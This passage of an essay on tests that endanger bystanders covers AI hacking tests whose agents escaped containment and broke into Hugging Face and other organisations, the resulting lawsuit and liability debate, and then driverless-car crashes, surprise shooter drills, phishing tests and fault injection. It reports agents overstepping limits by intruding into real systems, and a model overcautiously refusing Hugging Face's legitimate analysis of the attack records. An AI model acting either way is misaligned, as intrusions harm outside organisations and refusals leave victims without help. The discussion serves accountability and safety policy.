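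Testers who choose a live connection, perhaps because a sealed mock-up would be too easy to recognise, know that the model may reach strangers. They therefore have to justify that risk before starting and can't later call the contact unforeseeable. They should ask whether a copy of the relevant websites would do instead. They should also get permission from the owners of any system the model is supposed to attack, block access to everything else as far as possible, and have someone ready to cut the connection. The prompt needs to state which targets are off limits, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

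When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, the company could fairly call it unexpected. By July, it was running similar tests after containment had failed twice. Although OpenAI hadn't chosen to expose Hugging Face, it had chosen to continue with better evidence that an escape was possible. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that, after so much publicity, the next developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

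### What the tests cost

Hugging Face had to stop the attack, replace stolen keys and work out what the intruder had done. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported. It also contacted the FBI. For nine days after the break-in began, it didn't know the attacker was an AI company's test, so it had to assume the intruder might be a criminal or a foreign government. OpenAI held records that could have answered many of Hugging Face's questions, but until 20 July neither company knew they were investigating the same attack.

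Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5 and an older Claude model, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's safeguards had mistakenly blocked the victim of a hacking test for which OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards. Hugging Face eventually used GLM 5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own servers.

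A verification scheme like the ones Anthropic offers some security professionals could prevent such refusals, but only if the victim joined before the attack, because a company in an emergency can't wait for approval. Developers could offer confirmed victims faster approval, and a developer whose own test caused the damage could supply the analysis itself.

The losses of Anthropic's victims are harder to estimate, partly because Anthropic has not named the victims. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked lost records, and its users lost control of personal or business data. The organisations affected in January found out more than six months later, when the events would have been harder to trace.

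OpenAI used 3 million hours of processing time on specialised AI chips for its own inquiry and examined more than 7 billion log entries. Three experts told Forlini that the computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million. The company may have taken it from its existing research budget, in which case the inquiry mostly delayed other research rather than adding to spending. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

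Some of that spending helped outsiders. The agents had used flaws in JFrog's software, and OpenAI told JFrog how to reproduce them so that JFrog could protect its other customers. But OpenAI spent most of the money finding out what its own agents had done, and the spending did not repay Hugging Face for its staff's time.

### Hugging Face asks for $100 million of computing power

On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to publish the complete records of what OpenAI's agents had done, so that researchers could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He said he had also asked for $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build defences against AI attacks.

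OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* a few days later. On 31 July, Delangue told CNN that the companies were having "good conversations". *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that, when asked whether he would sue if OpenAI refused, he said he didn't want to and that his company didn't necessarily have the legal resources. OpenAI's technical report later described the agents' actions in detail, which partly meets the request for records. Neither company has announced an agreement on the computing power.

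The $100 million is more like a contribution to public safety than compensation, because it would pay for defences that many organisations could use. It was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and it is more than six times the highest estimate for OpenAI's own inquiry. The money would also benefit Hugging Face, whose business depends on developers using its site.

The Next Web suggests that the sum OpenAI owes depends on whether this was the first attack by autonomous AI agents or merely a badly configured test. If it was a badly configured test, it writes, OpenAI would owe an apology and not a fund. But if OpenAI configured the test badly, the case for repaying Hugging Face's own losses seems stronger. The novelty of the attack matters only to the larger request, because a new danger to everyone is a reason to invest in shared defences.

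Delangue's reluctance to sue shows how weak a victim's position can be even when the other side admits what happened. Hugging Face is small, it had a good relationship with OpenAI before the attack, and a lawsuit would take up its staff's time. The companies in Anthropic's incidents would have to weigh similar concerns, and their losses may be smaller.

### The lawsuit and California's AB 316

On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that an OpenAI spokesperson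 called the attack a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at its opening stage, with no ruling.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. To show that the attack affected it, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond. A court may find this effect too indirect, since LASST's computers were not attacked and responding to AI incidents is close to its ordinary work.

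The computer crime claim depends on what OpenAI's staff knew or suspected. LASST alleges that they caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact that one suspects. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The warnings in May, June and early July support LASST's argument. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaw it had found, and that it wasn't avoiding the facts because it investigated an alert and shut down a server.

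LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. Even if LASST wins, the injunction might change less than he hopes, because an order against *knowingly* breaking into computers would not clearly cover another accident. An order requiring specific precautions, such as live monitoring and an outside check of the barrier before each test, would push for that change more directly.

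LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI therefore can't escape responsibility just by saying that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

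AB 316 removes that one defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. OpenAI could accept that it answers for its agents and still deny that anyone at the company knew about the break-in. A court would then have to decide whether this is a legitimate argument about knowledge or the barred defence in different words. The answer matters beyond this case because many hacking laws depend on a person's state of mind. Mishcon de Reya notes that the main offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and that the law may not cover a company that carelessly releases a system capable of hacking.

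### Why negligence is hard to prove

A victim who wanted money could instead sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Intent wouldn't matter. The hard part would be showing what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

Courts can judge reasonable care in older activities by established practice, but hacking tests on advanced AI are new, and several leading developers made serious mistakes in the same year. If a court relied on what the industry normally did, poor practice across the industry could excuse each company. Judges and juries would also have to understand cutting-edge research, as the law professor Keith Porcaro points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Most of the evidence is in the developer's records, which a victim may see only after starting an expensive lawsuit.

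Whether OpenAI took enough care is debatable. Its agents used flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about, so no developer could have fixed them in advance. But a careful developer might have paused the tests for longer after 5 July, or had someone watch them closely once they resumed.

A negligence claim over Anthropic's incidents looks stronger, because the models left through an open connection that a simple check might have revealed. But Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other for the misunderstanding. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but it has not thereby accepted legal liability. It also says its models used basic techniques against weak security, so a court might reduce the compensation of a victim that protected its systems poorly.

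### The case for strict liability

Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, which would avoid the argument about reasonable care. American courts use this category for work such as blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however carefully people do it. Anyone who does such work is strictly liable, so they generally pay for the harm it causes even if they took every precaution. A victim would still have to show that the test caused the harm, but not that the tester was careless.

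There are good reasons to make developers pay for every escape from a hacking test. The developer decides when to run the test, which safeguards to remove and how much to spend on containment. The victims have no say in these decisions and usually don't know that the test exists. Having to pay for every escape would give the developer a reason to improve its barriers beyond what a court might consider reasonable, and to skip tests that aren't worth the risk.

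Porcaro admits courts might refuse. They have traditionally reserved the category for physical dangers, but the victims of these tests lost data, time and control of their systems. He thinks courts could extend the category, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could also act.

His proposal is also broader than the problem requires. It could make both the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it liable for the full harm, so a small business might have to pay for an accident it could not have predicted or prevented. A narrower rule could cover only tests of a model's hacking ability with safeguards reduced. Developers have the most control over these tests and can usually afford to pay for the harm, and outsiders are least protected from them.

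Developers might object to strict liability because it could discourage safety testing, which benefits the public. This would be a serious problem if the bills were large enough to stop useful tests. But developers can run tests offline behind several barriers, and the benefits of a worthwhile test should normally exceed the cost of repairing a few companies' systems. If the public gains most of the benefit, that is a reason for the public to share the bill, perhaps through no-fault compensation, rather than leave it with Hugging Face.

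A greater danger is that strict liability would make companies less willing to look for victims. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed. If developers had to pay for every break-in they found, a less scrupulous one might not search. Strict liability would therefore need to come with a duty to keep records of these tests, let outsiders inspect those records and report any test that reached real systems. The penalty for concealing a break-in would need to be larger than what the developer would pay after reporting it.

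## Driverless cars tested on public roads

Tests of driverless cars can kill bystanders, whereas the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 lost data and working time. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly injured another in San Francisco in 2023. Neither woman had agreed to take part in a test. But human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, and the best driverless cars now seem to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

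### What Uber's car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

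The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
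|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but it held off braking for one second |
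| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It left real emergencies to the employee, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking at that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had responded at once.

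Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but even an imperfect system would have given her another chance. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system available during tests.

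### Whom investigators blamed and prosecutors charged

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

But the NTSB also held that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone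 safety division or formal safety plan. The other contributing factors the NTSB named were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors charged the employee with negligent homicide, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber. Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death.

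It was reasonable to hold the employee responsible, since watching the road was her job. But others had decided to test with one driver, leave the recordings unchecked and switch off Volvo's automatic braking, which left her attention as the only protection in an emergency. A family that sued would also have struggled to use the NTSB report, the best account of those decisions, because federal law bars such reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

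### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In a video call the next morning, Cruise employees left the dragging out of their summary, and the part of the video that showed it did not play because of a technical fault, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but neither its written report nor its follow-up ten days after the crash mentioned the dragging.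 NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

| Payment by Cruise | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million, reportedly | Her injuries |
| Civil penalty from NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |
| Penalty from California's utilities regulator | $112,500 | 15 days of withholding information, at $7,500 a day |

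The settlement figure comes from *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024). The three public penalties totaled about a fifth of the settlement, and all of them were for what Cruise told regulators rather than how its car behaved. The California penalty was the maximum available, though Cruise had at first offered $75,000. The regulator also rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024), but Cruise published the findings of its own inquiry.

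Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise much more than the fines. California suspended its driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. It laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024), and General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. The threat of suspension gives companies a strong reason to avoid crashes, but it can also tempt them to hide those that happen. Regulators therefore need to check what happened without relying on the company's description.

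### Why developers test on public roads

Simulators and closed tracks can expose a car to dangers that its designers have thought of, but public roads also produce unexpected ones. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the policy institute RAND, examined how far road testing can go towards proving that driverless cars are safe, and they consider extensive testing on public roads essential. Engineers can recreate an airbag's well-defined working conditions in a laboratory, but a car has to cope with whatever it meets. This is a good reason for some road tests, but it does little to justify Uber's, because a person crossing away from a crosswalk is an ordinary event that Uber could have staged on a track.

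Kalra and Paddock first asked how many miles cars would have to drive without a single death to show that they were at least as safe as people. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death and C is the desired level of confidence, the required number of miles is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At the human rate, about three people would be expected to die over that distance, and the chance of no deaths would be only 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

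That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison for reported injuries would take only 161 million miles.

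The calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed, though it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that it also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Developers keep updating their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. But developers also have other evidence, including simulations and near misses, and a fleet of thousands of cars would cover the distance much faster.

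Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that test-driving alone can't prove these cars safe before their release. They recommended developing other methods and running pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. Their result means that developers can't promise, and critics can't reasonably demand, complete proof of safety before the public is exposed.

### The cost of waiting

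Delaying driverless cars can also cause deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and spread faster. By 2070, the early cars save 1.1 million lives and the later ones 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run and usually in the short run.

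Much of this follows from the assumption that cars learn by driving more miles, so releasing them early makes them safe sooner. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless-car company and said he had no influence on the work.

The model assumes that early driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, but Kalra conceded that there was no accepted way to tell when a car reaches that point. By the formula she and Paddock used, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving. The model also offers little support for a test like Uber's, because a second safety driver and working emergency brakes would have added expense and perhaps a short delay, not the 20 years that separate the two scenarios.

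### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated the human rate from police records and adjusted it for where Waymo's cars drive and for injuries that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

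Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of baseline alone, though the researchers' employer has an interest in the result. The human average is also fairly easy to beat, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. The study covers too few miles to establish whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would prove little.

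A good average safety record can also hide a danger to a particular group. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases that autumn in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, including some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December. Crash statistics don't include such cases unless a car hits someone, and the people at risk are children who cross the road expecting traffic to stop.

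### Three principles from medicine

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) argue that developers should borrow three rules from medical research when they test technology that can seriously harm people. They discuss the Uber crash at length, and the same rules can also apply to Cruise.

The first rule is informed consent, including a real chance to opt out. Safety drivers and taxi passengers can give it, and so can people who try unfinished features in their own cars, as many Tesla owners do, though Millar and Heppner doubt that these drivers fully understand their role. A pedestrian can opt out only by avoiding the street. A traffic count done for investigators on the road where Herzberg was hit found about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day and 66 pedestrians, and no company could get signed consent from all of them. A city could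 hold public hearings, publish the routes and refuse permission on residents' behalf. That would be more like moderators consenting for a Reddit community than a patient consenting individually, and it would still bind people who had voted against it.

The standard-of-care rule bars researchers from withholding an effective treatment to test a new one unless evidence suggests the new one is at least as good. Millar and Heppner argue that Volvo's braking system was the standard of care in Tempe and that Uber withheld it from everyone on the road. Uber switched the system off because of a technical conflict, which it should have resolved before testing the car on public roads. In the Cruise crash, the missing safeguard was a human driver. Most people who had just run over a pedestrian would get out and look before moving the car. If a company removes the driver, its car has to be able to do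 the equivalent, which might mean staying still after hitting a person until someone has checked underneath.

The last rule, adverse event reporting, requires developers to disclose harm promptly, as drug companies must. Millar and Heppner suggest using the reports to inform the public and to stop a test when harm passes an agreed limit. Cruise broke an existing legal duty to report crashes. Uber failed at an earlier stage, collecting evidence about its drivers' attention but rarely looking at it.

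The standard of care would have helped Herzberg more than the other two rules. It is also the most useful rule for protecting bystanders, because it doesn't depend on finding and informing every pedestrian.

### Can later benefits justify an earlier risk?

Every driver already puts strangers at risk without asking them. Society accepts this partly because most people benefit from road transport, and it lets learners practise in real traffic because they can't become experienced drivers any other way. A driverless test could be justified the same way if it added no more risk than a supervised learner does. Each person exposed would face a very small danger, and many of them would later use safer roads.

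Uber's test did not meet that condition. A learner driver has an instructor who is expected to watch the road and a car whose brakes have not been disabled. The test car was also driving an 11.2-mile loop for Uber's own purposes, adding to ordinary traffic, whereas a driverless taxi carrying a passenger may replace a trip by a human driver.

Waymo's results don't justify Uber's test in hindsight, because Waymo developed its own cars. Uber did learn from the crash, and told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. But a staged crossing on a track could have revealed the same fault, so Uber learned very little from her death that it could not have learned safely.

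Even a well-run test spreads its risks unevenly. Herzberg had no home address, according to the local fire department. People without a car spend more time on foot beside fast traffic, and many can't afford taxis. They benefit from driverless cars mainly if those cars hit fewer pedestrians, so a developer should have to justify testing near them with good results for pedestrians specifically, including at night and away from crosswalks.

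## Emergency drills, fake phishing emails and planned outages

A test car on a public road puts people in real danger. Other safety tests only simulate a danger, as in an emergency drill or a fake phishing email, or cause a limited failure on purpose, as when engineers switch off part of a working computer system. But people who don't know that a shooting drill is a drill are as frightened as they would be in a real attack, and a planned outage leaves people without a service just as an accidental one would. AI companies may want to borrow these methods, for example by switching off a model for an hour to find out whether its customers can cope.

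### The Hawthorn Center drill

The Hawthorn Center was a state-run psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, Michigan. On 21 December 2022, it held a drill without telling the patients, their families or most of the staff, Law&Crime reported. A frightened voice on the loudspeakers announced that there were intruders in the building, and a second announcement said that two men with AR-15 rifles had fired shots.

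Employees hid with the children behind barricades of furniture and gave them hairbrushes and other ordinary items as weapons, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024). They hid for nearly an hour, according to a lawsuit summarised by NCJA, an American criminal justice association. Some sent relatives what they thought were their last messages.

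The hospital had not told the police either. Employees called the emergency number, and officers from four agencies arrived with body armour and high-powered weapons. ClickOnDetroit's *Court approves $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024) reports that some employees had suspected a drill but came to believe the attack was real when they saw that the heavily armed police plainly thought so.

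Two employees had orders to walk through the building as the intruders. One of them later sued, and ClickOnDetroit's *Employee held at gunpoint during unannounced active shooter drill* (2023) gives his account. He didn't know that nobody had warned the people inside, and he feared losing his job if he refused. He ignored his supervisor's request to carry an object. If he had carried one and officers had taken it for a gun, they might have shot him. Police met the two men outside, ordered them to the ground and held him in handcuffs for at least half an hour. The victims' lawyer, Robin Wagner, said the employee who read out an announcement had asked whether it was a good idea, and that after supervisors ordered her to go ahead, her real fear made the announcement more convincing.

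The two supposed intruders were to check that every room was locked and everyone was hidden. The hospital could have learned that from an announced drill, and employees had been warned of earlier drills, according to the NCJA summary. Deception could add only evidence of how people behave when they think they are about to die, and it is hard to see how the hospital could have used that evidence to justify terrifying children in psychiatric care. The state's health department pointed out that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires state psychiatric hospitals to analyse possible emergencies at least every two years, but this requirement is a reason to hold exercises, not to deceive people in them.

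A one-sentence announcement over the loudspeaker could have made the drill harmless. The lawsuits alleged that some patients harmed themselves afterwards and that their symptoms grew worse. No court tested those claims, because the state settled for $13 million without admitting wrongdoing. Associated Press' *Michigan is paying $13M after shooter drill terrified psychiatric hospital for kids* (2024) reports that 50 children would each receive roughly $60,000. Ninety staff members would receive an average of more than $50,000, with individual payments based on their scores in a trauma exam, and lawyers would receive more than $3 million. A judge approved the settlement in October 2024, more than 21 months after the drill.

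Warning the police about a drill is not enough if the staff are not told. Courthouse News describes a lawsuit by an Oregon teacher over a surprise drill at her school in April 2013. She says the school district told the sheriff's office but not the teachers, and that she developed post-traumatic stress disorder and could not go back to work there. The district had warned the sheriff's office so that officers would not respond to emergency calls from the school during the drill. That prevented an armed response, but a teacher who called about a real emergency then might have got no help.

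### What school drills do to pupils

About 95% of public schools in the United States hold active-shooter drills. Many only have pupils lock the door, turn off the lights and keep quiet, while a few use actors and blank ammunition.

In 2021, researchers working with Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence, published a study of social media posts around active shooter drills at 114 schools in 33 states. Volunteers at a gun violence prevention organisation supplied the dates of the drills. The researchers collected about 28 million posts from the 90 days before and after each drill. The posts came from people who followed a school's Twitter account or lived in its district, and from related Reddit forums. The researchers used software trained on Reddit forums about stress, anxiety and depression to estimate which posts showed signs of these conditions.

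The share of posts showing stress or anxiety rose from 28.1% before the drills to 39.9% after them, an increase of 42%. The share showing depression rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, or 39%. Both shares barely changed in a similar number of posts from people elsewhere. Mass shootings in the news could have caused some of the distress, so the researchers repeated the analysis without schools in states where one had happened. The increases fell to about 30%.

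These figures call for caution. Software judged which posts were anxious, which is not the same as a diagnosis, and it put more than a quarter of posts in that category even before the drills. Many of the posters had only a loose connection to the school and were probably not in the building, so it would be surprising if one drill changed what they wrote for three months. The comparison posts were a random sample from other places, not posts from similar schools that had held no drill. Twitter doesn't allow users under 13, so the study provides little direct evidence about young children. The researchers also did not record what kind of drill each school held, so their results can't show schools whether a calm lockdown exercise does the same harm as one in which a masked man fires blanks.

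Congress asked for a broader review, which the National Academies published in August 2025 as *School Active Shooter Drills*. Its committee called the evidence on mental health "limited and mixed". In some studies pupils felt better prepared after a drill, and in others they were more afraid or distressed, especially if they were already vulnerable. The committee was not asked whether drills save lives or whether schools should stop holding them.

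The National Academies committee was much firmer about realism, recommending that states ban deception and intense simulations from school drills and that schools announce every drill to pupils, staff and parents in advance. No study has directly compared realistic drills with plain ones, so this advice rests on professional consensus and on research into how children learn, which suggests that very frightened people learn badly. The committee also found no evidence that simulation or deception makes people feel better prepared.

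Plain drills, by contrast, do seem to teach people what to do. The committee cites research in a New York school district where pupils and staff needed four to seven lockdown drills to carry out about 80% of the procedure correctly. Further drills brought no improvement. A separate study found that people kept the skills for several years. Schools can measure this progress without frightening anyone, and can see when more drills stop helping.

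The committee's other advice is mostly practical:

- Announce the start and the end of the drill, in forms that deaf pupils and those still learning English can follow.
- Let a distressed pupil step away, and offer a discussion instead to those who would find the drill too hard.
- Check on vulnerable pupils and staff afterwards.
- Hold full simulations for police and paramedics outside school hours, without pupils and without forcing staff to attend.

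Even a small realistic element in a drill can upset children. Some schools rattle door handles to check that teachers have locked up, and people told the committee that this distressed some pupils who knew it was coming. In a 2023 RAND survey, 57% of teachers in rural schools said their drills included at least one realistic element, compared with 32% in urban schools.

### GoDaddy's holiday bonus

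Phishing means using messages to trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. These tests are far milder than a false report of gunmen, but the sender can still choose a cruel topic.

In December 2020 the domain registrar GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test, an email offering a $650 holiday bonus to anyone who filled in a form with personal details. The company had already told them there would be no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*. About 500 people clicked. GoDaddy apologised after the test became public. NDTV quotes a spokesman as saying that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today" but that the company needed to be more sensitive.

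The spokesman's point about real attacks is fair, since criminals have no reason to avoid painful subjects and a false bonus is an obvious lure. But the email was a poor test of caution. The Copper Courier reports that it came from GoDaddy's own domain, so an employee who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy's Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* argues that employees should learn to deflect reasonable threats, but that companies should not make them responsible for every threat.

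### Eight months of fake emails at UC San Diego Health

The usual justification for these tests is that they train people to resist real attacks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues checked this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), using data from UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. In 2023, the provider sent ten different fake emails to 19,789 employees over eight months, one per person each month.

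The provider had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw training material. This was either a page to read or a set of questions, and was either general or about the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, a holdout group, people who clicked saw only an error page. The benefit of training was uncertain enough to justify leaving them untrained, because an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation had found that such training did no good and perhaps some harm.

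The trained groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the fake emails than the holdout group did. The subject of the email mattered much more. The table gives click rates for five of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged together.

| Subject of the fake email | Holdout group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
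| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An improvement of 1.7 points is unlikely to stop a real attack, because a criminal may need only one person to click. If a criminal emails 50 people who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

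People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished a question-and-answer session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those in the same groups who had not finished one. The questions may have taught them something, or these people may already have been more careful. Among those who received the plain page, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5% increase in the odds of clicking again. Staff also take a separate security course every year, and Ho and colleagues found no sign that people who had taken it recently did better.

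These results weaken the case for upsetting lures. An announcement about vacation policy fooled almost a third of the staff, so an employer that wants a difficult test doesn't need to promise money to people who have just lost their bonus. Training also made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the vacation email. A high failure rate shows that people are easy to deceive but doesn't by itself protect them. The employer might do more good by spending the money on better email filters, or on login methods that don't depend on a password someone can steal.

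UC San Diego Health seems to have protected its employees better than GoDaddy did, judging by GoDaddy's bonus email. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer sent fake emails, though not when, and it had assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The outside researchers saw only anonymised records. But the employer held no debriefing apart from the training page, so someone in the holdout group who clicked and saw an error message might never find out that it was a test. The employer had to stay silent while the trial was running, but it could have explained everything to everyone once the trial ended.

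### Breaking a service on purpose

Engineers have a better argument for realistic tests. In fault injection, they deliberately cause a failure, such as a crashed server or a slow network connection, and watch how the rest of the system responds. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down some of the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are there to handle any problems.

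Engineers can do much of this testing on a copy of the system, but a copy never fully matches the original. The real service has more traffic, older settings and connections that nobody wrote down. A backup server may work in the copy and then fail in the real service because someone forgot to renew its password. If engineers discover this during a planned outage at a quiet time, they can switch the main server back on, which may not be possible during a real breakdown.

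Google's Chubby lock service shows how a system can become dangerous by being too reliable. When a program runs on many computers, they have to agree on which one is in charge of a task. Chubby settles this by giving one of them a lock, which the others must wait for. The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that teams at Google began to build products as if it never would. When it did fail, their products failed too, and many users noticed.

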